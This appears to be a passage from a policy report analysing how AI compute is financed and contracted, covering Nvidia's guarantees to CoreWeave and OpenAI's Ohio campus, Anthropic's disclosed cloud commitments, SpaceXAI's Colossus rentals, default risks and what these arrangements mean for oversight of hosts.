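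Nvidia also rents computing power from companies that bought its chips. CoreWeave runs a $1.6 billion data centre in Plano, Texas, for Nvidia's own use. Nvidia has an ordinary business reason to rent, because it needs a lot of computing power to design chips and develop software. But renting also means that part of the money a neocloud uses to pay for Nvidia's chips comes from Nvidia.

A promise to rent capacity that nobody else wants is more unusual. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes an order, initially worth $6.3 billion, that Nvidia placed with CoreWeave in September 2025. Under its terms, CoreWeave first sells what it can to its own customers and Nvidia takes the rest. Such a backstop may never cost Nvidia anything, yet it can make a loan possible. In the worked example, a promise to pay at least 83 percent of the original rent would cover the running costs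 and the whole loan repayment. A lender could then rely mainly on Nvidia's credit rather than the tenant's.

The promise is also cheap for Nvidia as long as defaults are rare. Suppose the whole $1 billion in the example goes to Nvidia, which earns a gross margin of 72 percent, or $720 million. If the tenant leaves after two years and Nvidia takes over the machines, Nvidia would pay about $665 million in costs and repayments for the other two years. It would still have made a small profit on the sale, and it could use the machines. If the tenant leaves at the start, Nvidia would pay $1.33 billion, far more than it earned on the sale.

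The main danger is that many tenants leave at once. Neoclouds would call on Nvidia's promises when demand for computing power was weak and Nvidia was selling fewer chips. Nvidia's conditional agreements with AI clouds total up to $32 billion, about two thirds of its sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprises in the October quarter, so it could probably bear the cost. That total is also much less than the $105 billion of payments Nvidia may have to cover for OpenAI's site in Ohio.

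The promises cover only part of the neoclouds' risk. CoreWeave's $6.3 billion agreement equals about 13 percent of its debt and 5 percent of the $132.5 billion that customers had committed to pay it by September 2026.

Nvidia has also begun to bring in other investors. In August 2026 it announced a plan to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield, according to Fortune (2026). If the plan succeeds, Nvidia will help decide who gets loans as well as chips.

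### More choice for labs, or more power for Nvidia?

Neoclouds arguably widen access by giving labs an alternative to the hyperscalers. A lab that can rent from CoreWeave can bargain harder with Microsoft or Google, and it doesn't have to give CoreWeave a stake or let CoreWeave sell its models. CoreWeave's customers also include smaller developers, such as Cohere and Perplexity, as well as trading firms, drug researchers and makers of self-driving vehicles. The share of CoreWeave's revenue that came from its largest customer fell from 72 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 45 percent a year later, when the second largest provided 20 percent.

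But small customers still get very little of this capacity. Only about 2 percent of CoreWeave's revenue comes from customers who rent on demand. The company also offers a service for running customers' models, which smaller firms can use without renting whole clusters. It expects this service to reach at least $250 million of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, little more than 1 percent of the $20 billion or more it expects overall. By comparison, Meta signed contracts with CoreWeave worth $14.2 billion in 2025 and $21 billion in 2026, and OpenAI's agreements with the company add up to $22.4 billion. Much of the new supply therefore goes to companies that already have some of the largest computing fleets in the world.

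The case that control has moved to Nvidia rests on its many roles in CoreWeave's business. Nvidia supplies most of CoreWeave's chips, owns shares in the company, rents computing power from it, and has promised to take some of its unsold capacity. If Nvidia delivers late, Google and Amazon can use chips they designed themselves, but CoreWeave can't. Sacra argues that Nvidia has used CoreWeave as a friendly sales channel against Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all building competing chips. A neocloud that wanted to buy many AMD chips would have to consider whether Nvidia would be as generous with its next investment or delivery.

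Both arguments are partly right because they concern different decisions. Nvidia strongly influences which neoclouds can grow and which chips they buy. It has much less influence over who uses the chips, because the neocloud has usually promised them to a particular customer before buying them. When a hyperscaler such as Microsoft is CoreWeave's customer, the hyperscaler decides who gets the computing power, even though CoreWeave owns the chips.

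CoreWeave also has some power of its own while chips are scarce. Agrawal said several customers were competing for each GPU and that the company gave priority to strategically important business. In November Intrator said CoreWeave could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was choosing to hold some back. A small lab that turns to a neocloud because another company controls its access to computing power may therefore find that the neocloud controls it too.

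### Who takes the chips after a default

If CoreWeave's subsidiary defaults on the $8.5 billion loan, it has to repay the debt early. Since it has probably already spent the money on chips, the lenders would turn to their collateral. They have first claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns and on the shares in the subsidiary. If the customer is still paying, the lenders would probably do better to take the shares, because they would get the chips and the income together and the machines could keep running. If the customer has left, they may have to sell the chips.

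The loan is non-recourse, with limited exceptions, so the lenders normally can't pursue CoreWeave's other assets if the project fails. But only about $3.7 billion of the $35.1 billion that CoreWeave owed in June 2026 was non-recourse. Lenders holding most of its debt can therefore make claims beyond a single project, so a serious problem at one site could spread to others.

In the worked example, the lenders are still owed $438 million after two years. They get all of it back if they can sell the chips, or the company that owns them, for at least 44 percent of what the chips cost. That seems achievable if a single neocloud defaults because it was badly run, but in a general slump other lenders would be selling similar chips at the same time. The buyers would probably be companies with plenty of cash, mostly hyperscalers and perhaps Nvidia. A wave of defaults could therefore undo much of the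 diversity that neoclouds have brought to the market.

Most banks and investment funds can't run an AI cluster, so lenders that took one over would have to keep CoreWeave's staff or hire another operator. The building often belongs to a landlord who will want any unpaid rent. Moving the racks elsewhere takes time, and they earn nothing until another site has enough power and cooling for them.

The tenant may lose money as well as computing power. At the end of March 2026 CoreWeave had recorded $7.5 billion of deferred revenue, mostly money for services it hadn't yet provided. In November it expected another $9 billion of advance payments and deposits within three months. A lab that has paid in advance has in effect lent money to its host. Unless it has negotiated a claim on the chips, it may rank behind the secured lenders for repayment.

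A change of owner also raises a safety problem that ordinary debt agreements aren't designed to handle. Lenders want to recover their money, so they will tend to choose the highest bidder. Export rules limit where a buyer can send advanced chips, but they don't ensure that a domestic buyer has good security or checks its customers. A government that relies on CoreWeave to keep records of large training runs would want the same duty to apply to anyone who takes over the machines.

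### Oversight of smaller hosts

Debt also makes it harder for a neocloud to act against its largest customers. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's biggest customer paid it about $935 million, and CoreWeave's net interest was $536 million. Suspending that customer for three months over a suspected safety violation could leave CoreWeave unable to pay its lenders. Amazon or Google would also lose money by suspending a major lab, but they could rely on their other profitable businesses. CoreWeave expects to keep depending on a few customers because their contracts are long, according to extracts from its annual filing in *Primary documents*. A regulator that wants neoclouds to enforce rules may therefore have to order suspensions itself or protect neoclouds from default during them.

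Security is another concern, because a lab's most valuable models may sit on the host's machines. Anyone who copies a model's parameters can run it without the lab's permission. CoreWeave had 2,189 employees at the end of 2025 and Nebius had 1,371, far fewer than a hyperscaler has. Size is only a crude guide to security, though. CoreWeave works with the defence contractor Leidos on secure computing for the American military and intelligence agencies, which suggests it can meet demanding standards for at least some customers. A small neocloud with no such customers has less reason to pay for the same protection.

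A neocloud can easily check its customers when it has only a few and each signs a contract worth billions. Checking becomes harder when a customer rents the machines to someone else. If Microsoft rents a cluster from CoreWeave and uses it to serve another company, CoreWeave may know only that Microsoft is paying. A know-your-customer rule that covered only the first contract would not identify the company running the model.

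Whether a rule applies to neoclouds depends on how lawmakers define a cloud provider. A rule limited to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue would have missed Nebius in 2025, even though its customers included Microsoft and Meta. A threshold based on chips or electricity would work better. CoreWeave had more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power in September 2026, close to the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for all of its computing at the end of 2025.

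National borders also make neoclouds harder to regulate. Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam and runs or is building data centres in Finland, France and the United States. CoreWeave still had 88 percent of its long-term assets in the United States in March 2026, but by November it had contracts for more than 1.3 gigawatts of power abroad, including at sites in India, Indonesia and Spain. An American rule could apply to those sites because CoreWeave is an American company. To cover a foreign neocloud's sites abroad, the American government would need help from other governments or would have to attach conditions to the sale of the chips.

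## Labs that build or buy their own data centres

A lab can also depend less on cloud companies by taking control of more of the data centre. OpenAI has rented almost all of its computing power so far, but in August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease on a planned data centre campus in Ohio. SpaceXAI, by contrast, built the Colossus data centre for its own models and then rented it to Anthropic.

### From hourly rental to a chip of one's own

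| Step | What the lab gains | Who it still depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting by the hour | Freedom to start and stop | The host, which can raise prices or give the chips to someone else | CoreWeave's on-demand customers |
| Reserving a whole site | Enough linked chips for a large training run | The host, which owns the machines | OpenAI at Abilene |
| Leasing the chips | A direct right to particular machines for several years | The chips' owner, the operator and the landlord | Anthropic at Lake Mariner |
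| Buying chips for a leased building | Machines it can keep, move or sell | The landlord, lenders and the chipmaker | OpenAI in Ohio, if current plans hold |
| Owning the building and power supply | No landlord, and the option of renting the site out | Lenders, the chipmaker, and suppliers of fuel and grid connections | SpaceXAI at Colossus 2, at least for the building |
| Designing the chip | A lower price per chip and no wait behind a chipmaker's other customers | The design partner, the foundry and memory makers | Google's TPUs |

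A lab can take these steps in any order. OpenAI is developing its own chip while it still rents most of its machines.

Buying chips saves little if the lab has to borrow at a high interest rate. The neocloud in the earlier example rented out $1 billion of chips for $400 million a year and spent $80 million a year running them. If a lab bought the same chips with a four-year loan at 10 percent, it would repay $315 million a year. With running costs, it would spend $395 million a year, nearly the $400 million it would have paid in rent. At 5 percent interest, it would spend $362 million a year and save about a tenth. Either way, it would own four-year-old chips at the end, but it would have to keep repaying the loan even if it stopped needing the chips after two years.

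Whether owning data centres makes financial sense therefore depends a lot on the lab's credit. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says the company supports frontier labs because their revenue has grown faster than their ability to borrow.

Chips also go out of date much faster than buildings. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of its systems in the first half of the Ohio campus. If OpenAI replaced the chips every five years, it would buy four generations during its lease, for at least $600 billion at those prices. Even a lab that owned its buildings would pay most of its infrastructure budget to its chipmakers.

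### OpenAI in Texas and Ohio

OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It roughly tripled each year while OpenAI was a tenant, so a lab can grow quickly without owning data centres if its hosts can build fast enough. OpenAI's leaders had complained that Microsoft could not.

In 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for 10 gigawatts of data centres, some of them in the United Arab Emirates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026). Stargate gave OpenAI sites meant for its own use, but other companies own the land, buildings and chips at Abilene, the first of them. If Oracle withdrew its chips, OpenAI would have no obvious claim on the buildings.

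For its Ohio project, OpenAI will lease a campus directly from SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, without a cloud company in between (OpenAI, 2026). The campus will be on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. The lease covers about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment. Some reports give a figure of about 10 gigawatts because they include cooling and other needs. According to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026), this is the first campus that OpenAI has leased directly.

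OpenAI may also buy the chips. Nvidia has discussed financing the purchase, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, and Lilly puts the possible total at $350 billion. The companies have not announced an agreement, so OpenAI could still lease the chips or rent them from someone else.

Nvidia's statements differ on who will run the site. Nvidia (2026) names SB Energy as the operator of the data centre, but Nvidia wrote in a blog post the same day that OpenAI operates the "AI factory". Most likely SB Energy will look after the building and OpenAI will run the machines inside. In that case OpenAI would issue its own logins, and SB Energy could stop OpenAI's work only by cutting the power or ending the lease.

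None of this will make OpenAI independent of cloud companies soon. SB Energy expects to deliver the first 800 megawatts in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts in 2027, roughly what it forecasts, those 800 megawatts will add about 7 percent to its capacity.

OpenAI also has a financial interest in its landlord, SB Energy. It holds warrants in the company worth roughly $5.5 billion, according to CNA's *SB Energy to sell up to $500 million in shares*, and Nvidia has promised to invest $1.5 billion. If OpenAI's rent makes SB Energy more valuable, OpenAI will recover some of that money through its warrants.

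### How Nvidia's guarantee works

In July 2026, reports said that Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion for the whole Ohio campus. Nvidia's shares fell 5 percent. The price of insurance against a default on its bonds rose more in one day than on any day since active trading in it began the previous November, according to figures cited in Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). In August, Nvidia settled on a limit of $105 billion, according to Hong's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026).

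The guarantee shrank mainly because it covers less of the campus. The July plan was about $31 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, while the final guarantee is about $25 billion per gigawatt and covers the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia has an option to support the remaining 3.75 gigawatts. If it did so at the same rate, its total exposure would rise to almost $200 billion, not far below the figure that alarmed investors in July.

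The guarantee mainly protects the value of the finished site, although Nvidia says it also covers defined portions of lease and power payments. If OpenAI stops paying rent, SB Energy first looks for another tenant at the same price. If it can't find one, it tries to sell the site. Nvidia then pays the difference between what SB Energy recovers and a minimum value agreed in advance. If the minimum value of one building were $10 billion and the best offer were $6 billion, Nvidia would owe SB Energy $4 billion. Nvidia has kept the real formula and minimum values confidential, so outsiders can't estimate how much it is likely to pay.

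Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's rent does not cover unfinished buildings. It takes effect in stages between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays. The guarantee ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026). That condition supports State of AI's view that Nvidia is in effect lending OpenAI its credit rating. OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia pays, but that promise is worth little, because OpenAI would probably have run out of money by the time Nvidia had to pay.

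Nvidia can probably afford the risk if OpenAI pays for its chips. At a gross margin of 72 percent, $150 billion of chip sales would earn Nvidia $108 billion in gross profit, slightly more than the largest possible payment. The deal becomes much riskier if Nvidia also lends OpenAI the money for the chips, because if OpenAI became insolvent, Nvidia could lose the loan and also have to pay for the site.

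Nvidia argues that another tenant could take over a failed lab's data centre, because many other companies use Nvidia's chips. This depends on demand for AI holding up after the lab fails, as it does with the capacity that cloud companies build for a lab. It is also untested, because nobody has ever had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of several gigawatts, according to State of AI.

The guarantee gives Nvidia influence at the start of the project and again after a default. Under the agreement Nvidia attached to its July-quarter report, the landlord would sign the lease only if Nvidia provided the guarantee, so Nvidia could have blocked the deal by refusing. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia can choose to take over the lease instead of paying for the loss in value. It would then presumably have a large say in which company uses the site, much as Google would at Lake Mariner.

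The campus still needs funding. In August, Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* reported, citing people familiar with the project, that SB Energy would combine equity with loans and possibly bonds, and might raise some of the equity by selling its shares to the public. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reports that the company may postpone that sale until next year. OpenAI starts paying rent only when finished capacity becomes available, so during a delay it would go without the computing power but would not pay for it.

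### OpenAI's own chip

In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design with Broadcom's help. This plan probably accounts for all of the custom Broadcom chips in Cembalest's count of the labs' future capacity.

At a 72 percent gross margin, Nvidia spends about $28 to make chips it sells for $100. OpenAI would not save the full $72 by designing its own chips, because it would have to pay Broadcom and its own engineers, and it would bear the cost if the design turned out badly. But saving even half of Nvidia's margin on a fleet of several gigawatts would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

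OpenAI can't use the chip everywhere, however, because Nvidia has almost exclusive rights to supply the Ohio campus. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources say these rights cover only the first half of the campus. Either way, OpenAI has agreed to keep its own chip out of at least 4 gigawatts of its largest planned site, in return for the guarantee that made the lease possible. The lease lasts 20 years, so this concession could be expensive if the chip works well.

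### Why Anthropic leases

Anthropic has gone less far towards ownership. Its lease at Lake Mariner means it doesn't have to rent those TPUs through Google's cloud, but it owns neither the racks nor the buildings. Global Data Center Hub counted $482 million of capital spending in Anthropic's share-sale filing, a tiny fraction of the company's lease commitments.

Anthropic does not have enough cash to buy all the computing power it plans to use. Nvidia's estimate for Ohio implies that chips cost between $35 billion and $47 billion per gigawatt. The $131.7 billion that Anthropic held in June 2026 would buy roughly three to four gigawatts of chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. Anthropic has arranged up to five gigawatts with Amazon alone. Google's TPUs may be cheaper, but the comparison shows why a lab that wants to expand quickly would rather pay over time.

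Leasing can still give a lab some of the duties of an owner. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). It also promised to bring new power generation online and to use less electricity when grid demand is highest, which would give utilities some influence over when its chips can run at full speed. Anthropic is still working out how to handle the capacity it leases in existing data centres.

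### Why SpaceXAI rented out Colossus

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, built Colossus in Memphis to train its Grok models. Its parent company, SpaceX, now has about 1 gigawatt at the Colossus sites in Tennessee and Mississippi, according to The Straits Times. It rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic and later rented capacity to Google.

SpaceX told investors that it could train its own models and still offer some capacity to other companies. It said in its share-sale filing that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

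*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports a less flattering explanation from Bloomberg, that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. Data took too long to travel between them, the network was ageing, and Colossus 1 contained several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer sites use only Blackwell chips.

Mixing generations of chips can waste much of the computing power in a large training run. If half of the chips finish a step in one second and the other half take two seconds for the same amount of work, the faster chips will spend half their time waiting. Engineers can give the slower chips less work, but this makes the software more complicated. Distance was probably a smaller problem than the network equipment, since a signal crosses ten miles of optical fibre in about 0.08 milliseconds.

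Even if Colossus 1 is awkward for SpaceX's training, Anthropic could still use it to serve customers or to do smaller training runs that stay within the site. Neither use would need a fast connection to SpaceX's other campuses.

The technical trouble doesn't fully explain the decision, because Anthropic's agreements also cover capacity at Colossus 2. Money probably mattered too, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month once the capacity was fully available. SpaceX published the terms in a share-sale filing weeks before its listing in June. Five months of rent would exceed the roughly $6 billion that xAI spent on Colossus in 2024, although the site grew afterwards.

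Because SpaceX owned Colossus 1, it could rent it to a paying customer instead of using it for Grok. A lab that had committed to renting Colossus 1 for several years would have had to keep paying for machines it couldn't use well, unless its contract allowed subletting. But the chips SpaceX rents out are no longer available to its own lab, which already had the smallest fleet of the five that Epoch AI compared.

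### Who gains influence when the cloud company leaves

A lab that owns its chips and its building can't lose access because a cloud company suspends its account. Lenders and guarantors can take the site, but normally only after the lab has missed a payment or broken another term of its loan. Ownership is therefore a gain for a lab with steady income, but it may be a poor trade for a lab that depends on raising new money every year, which could lose its data centre as well as its growth in a bad year.

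If a lab's relations with Nvidia deteriorate, its installed chips keep working. Nvidia's influence grows slowly, as the lab needs new chips every few years to keep up with its competitors.

Electricity supply can limit a lab even when nothing else does. OpenAI expects existing lines to supply most of the power for the first 800 megawatts of the Ohio campus, but the rest needs new gas plants and transmission lines. Rules for connecting large users to the grid may also change. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules, according to IBTimes UK.

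When a lab leaves the cloud, a government loses a source of information, because a separate company no longer keeps records of what the lab rents and when. The government would have to rely on the lab's own reports, inspect the site, or ask the landlord and the power company, which could tell it little beyond how much electricity the site used.

The US Department of Energy controls part of the land for the Ohio campus, and the *Wall Street Journal* reports that the government will own the 9.2-gigawatt gas plant the campus relies on, with financing from Japan. The government could in principle make safety reporting a condition of using the land or the power. But the commerce and energy secretaries have been deeply involved in getting the campus built, which gives the government a reason to keep it running even if an inspector finds a problem.

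## What compute contracts oblige each side to do

A lab that rents its computing power needs to know what happens if the chips arrive late, if its own sales fall short of expectations, or if the host finds a customer who will pay more. Companies usually announce only a contract's total value, which reveals little about these terms. The best public evidence on them is the registration statement for Anthropic's share sale, which the company published on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 and 10 November.

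### The parts of a contract

Google's contract with SpaceX is fairly simple. According to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Lands Multi-Year Google Cloud Deal* (2026), Google agreed to pay about $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. The fee was lower while SpaceX was bringing the GPUs into service.

SpaceX had to provide all 110,000 GPUs by 30 September, with one extra month to make up any shortfall. If it was still short after that, Google could end the contract at once or keep the GPUs it had received and pay proportionally less. If SpaceX had provided only 88,000, the monthly fee would have fallen by a fifth, to $736 million. Google would not have received replacements for the missing chips, so the lower fee would have been little help to a lab that planned to use all 110,000 in one training run.

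Google will pay SpaceX about $30 billion if their contract for chips runs for its full 33 months. But after 31 December, either company can give 90 days' notice and leave. Google therefore has to pay, and SpaceX has to provide the chips, for only about the first six months, which cost $5.5 billion.

Anthropic's contract with Google binds the tenant for much longer, requiring Anthropic to spend at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in a draft of its filing, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If Anthropic used only $90 billion of Google's services, it would owe another $24.5 billion and get nothing for it. A minimum commitment like this lets the host order chips and build data centres with less worry about the tenant's future sales.

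Other contracts make payment depend on delivery. The neocloud Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. If Nscale misses its delivery or availability targets, Anthropic may be able to leave the contract.

A long contract can also protect a lab from rising prices. Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and says in its filing that the short-term compute it buys when demand exceeds its plans usually costs more per unit. But the cost of a long contract can change too. Anthropic can postpone some of its rent to Broadcom by issuing notes at 9 percent interest, and UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the rate rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. If interest compounded quarterly, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.9 billion in five years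 at 13 percent, compared with $1.56 billion at 9 percent. Broadcom could also convert the notes into Anthropic shares at 85 percent of the market price.

### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's amended IPO filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The total was $895.4 billion in the 2 November amendment, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and some payments run until 2045. Anthropic also has agreements with no fixed dollar commitment,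 worth an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion.

Tom's Hardware compiled the terms of the main contracts from the October filing. In the table, a "serious breach" means one the supplier fails to fix.

| Partner | Chips | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, leased as equipment | About $161.2 billion, before interest | Five-year leases; first capacity in 2026 | Only after a default |
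| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google |
| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated; payment depends on available capacity |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
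| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft does not deliver |
| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After missed delivery or availability targets, or a serious breach |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | After missed delivery milestones or a serious breach; either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure a site lease in time |
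| AMD | MI450 GPUs | Expected to exceed $20 billion; no fixed sum | First capacity in 2027 | After a serious breach by AMD |

These contracts add up to about $637 billion, excluding AMD and the estimated TPU purchases. If Anthropic counted the SpaceXAI contract in full, the other $264 billion of its total must come from agreements not in the table, probably including long data centre leases.

Press totals differ mainly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and each count includes different ones. The September draft listed at least $518 billion for six partners, about 80 percent of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of usage. The sums for Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft came to $413.7 billion at the time, which matches that share. SpaceXAI and AMD made up the rest of the total.

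A contract's exit terms matter more to control than its total value. Anthropic's contracts with Google and SpaceXAI are worth similar amounts on paper, but Anthropic must keep paying Google until 2033, even if a competitor offers a much better chip, whereas it can leave SpaceXAI next year. SpaceXAI can also leave, which lets it take back its machines or demand a higher price for staying without having to claim that Anthropic did anything wrong. Hosts may also have rights to suspend a customer for misconduct.

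A company outside the contract can sometimes affect whether the deal goes ahead. The $34.9 billion part of the Lambda contract probably concerns the data centre that Hut 8 is building in Nueces County, where Nvidia holds the lease. If Lambda needs Nvidia's agreement to use the building, Nvidia can influence whether Anthropic gets that capacity.

### How the SpaceXAI contract grew

Anthropic first announced in May that it would use all of Colossus 1. The agreement expanded several times over the next five months.

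| Date in 2026 | Payment | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May, SpaceX's share-sale filing | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | On 90 days' notice |
| 12 June, SpaceX's final prospectus | The same, for about 325,000 GPUs | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| September, Anthropic's draft filing | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | Largely on 90 days' notice |
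| 26 October, Anthropic's public filing | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery; up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, after periods ending in January and March 2027 |

In May the contract was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The monthly fee has since risen about two and a half times. Anthropic expects full delivery in December but gives no updated GPU count, so it is unclear how much of the increase pays for more chips and how much for newer or more expensive ones.

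SpaceX wanted the short notice period. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's statement on 28 May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". The next day, staff at the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it should publish the contracts, as American companies generally must if their business depends substantially on them. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on Anthropic, because it could easily rent the chips to others during the shortage or use them itself. It added that a contract either side could end with 90 days' notice was inconsistent with such dependence.

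SpaceX appears to use the clause widely. Its contract with Reflection AI also allows either side to give 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX On Track For Worst Day Since Nasdaq Debut*. Anthropic's longer initial periods are therefore a real concession, since they guarantee it the machines through the winter, though they also guarantee SpaceX the income.

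### What 90 days' notice puts at risk

At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $37.2 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, so SpaceXAI accounts for about 36 percent. By the same method, the Broadcom deal will cost about $32 billion a year, Google's $16 billion, Amazon's $11 billion and Microsoft's $7 billion.

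More than a third of that annual bill therefore goes to SpaceXAI, which will soon be able to leave at three months' notice. Anthropic would not necessarily lose a third of its computing power if it did. The estimate uses SpaceXAI's full monthly rate but spreads the other sums evenly over contracts that start slowly. It also leaves out several suppliers. Adding Nscale and Lambda, with each contract spread over about seven years, would lower SpaceXAI's share of the bill to about 32 percent. If SpaceXAI charges more per chip than the long-term suppliers, as short-term hosts usually do, its share of Anthropic's capacity will be smaller than its share of the bill.

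However, Anthropic's exposure to SpaceXAI could be greater in 2027 than the average suggests, because many of its other contracts will have barely started. Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI about $31 billion at the full rate from December 2026 to September 2027. If the $70.7 billion Anthropic must pay in the year to September includes that full amount, SpaceXAI accounts for at least 44 percent of the total.

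A lab that normally buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead also could not expect to find the same capacity elsewhere within 90 days, at least during a shortage. If SpaceXAI gave notice on the first day of a 90-day training run, Anthropic would have just enough time to finish the run before losing the chips, provided nothing went wrong.

Under the same clause, if demand for Claude fell after the initial periods ended, Anthropic could give notice, pay about $9.3 billion for the last three months and avoid the rest of the $120.5 billion. It has no such option with Google or Amazon.

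The notice period also lets either side renegotiate the price. SpaceXAI can threaten to leave if chips are scarce and market rents rise, and Anthropic can do the same if chips are plentiful and rents fall.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's commitments are also very large, but outsiders know much less about their terms. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own share sale, which Altman has said will not take place this year. It has no public filing comparable to Anthropic's that lists the minimums, delivery remedies and exit dates in its contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and other hosts.

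In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. That is more than twice Anthropic's minimum with Google and five times what OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026. OpenAI's agreements with CoreWeave add $22.4 billion. Without the payment schedule for the Microsoft deal, it is impossible to say how much OpenAI would owe Microsoft if it needed less in a particular year.

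Oracle committed about $40 billion to chips for OpenAI at Abilene, so if OpenAI left early, Oracle could have to rent a lot of hardware to someone else.

Some of OpenAI's other commitments are measured in gigawatts, so they are hard to compare with a minimum payment. It plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of the chips it is designing with Broadcom and six gigawatts of AMD's. The AMD shares it earns are a reward for deploying AMD's chips, so earning fewer of them if it deploys less is not the same as owing a penalty.

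CNA compares Anthropic's $518 billion with the $500 billion Stargate project. But OpenAI expects to share Stargate's costs with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, so the whole sum should not count as OpenAI's debt.

### Which side depends on the other

Anthropic's bills are much more predictable than its income. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. About 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. They have been spending far more than a year earlier but have not committed to continue.

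Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate, slightly less than the commitments due in the year to September 2027. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could meet those commitments even if revenue stopped growing. But if half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, payments will average about $117 billion a year after September 2027. Revenue would have to grow by more than 70 percent to cover those payments alone, with nothing left for staff or other costs.

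The hosts would also be in trouble if Anthropic could not pay. Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for 31 percent of its contractual obligations, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*, and Amazon built its New Carlisle data centre exclusively for Anthropic. Amazon could find other uses for the building and power supply, but fewer companies have software ready for Trainium chips than for Nvidia's. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA similarly considers TPUs harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's GPUs.

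SpaceX can rent its Nvidia chips to someone else more easily, but its income now depends heavily on one customer. "Customer B" provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. Once Anthropic pays $9.3 billion a quarter, it would provide almost half of SpaceX's revenue if the rest stayed the same, though growing payments from Google should keep Anthropic's share somewhat lower. SpaceX claims it could easily replace Anthropic, which is plausible in a shortage, but it would have to find customers for about $3.1 billion of capacity a month within 90 days.

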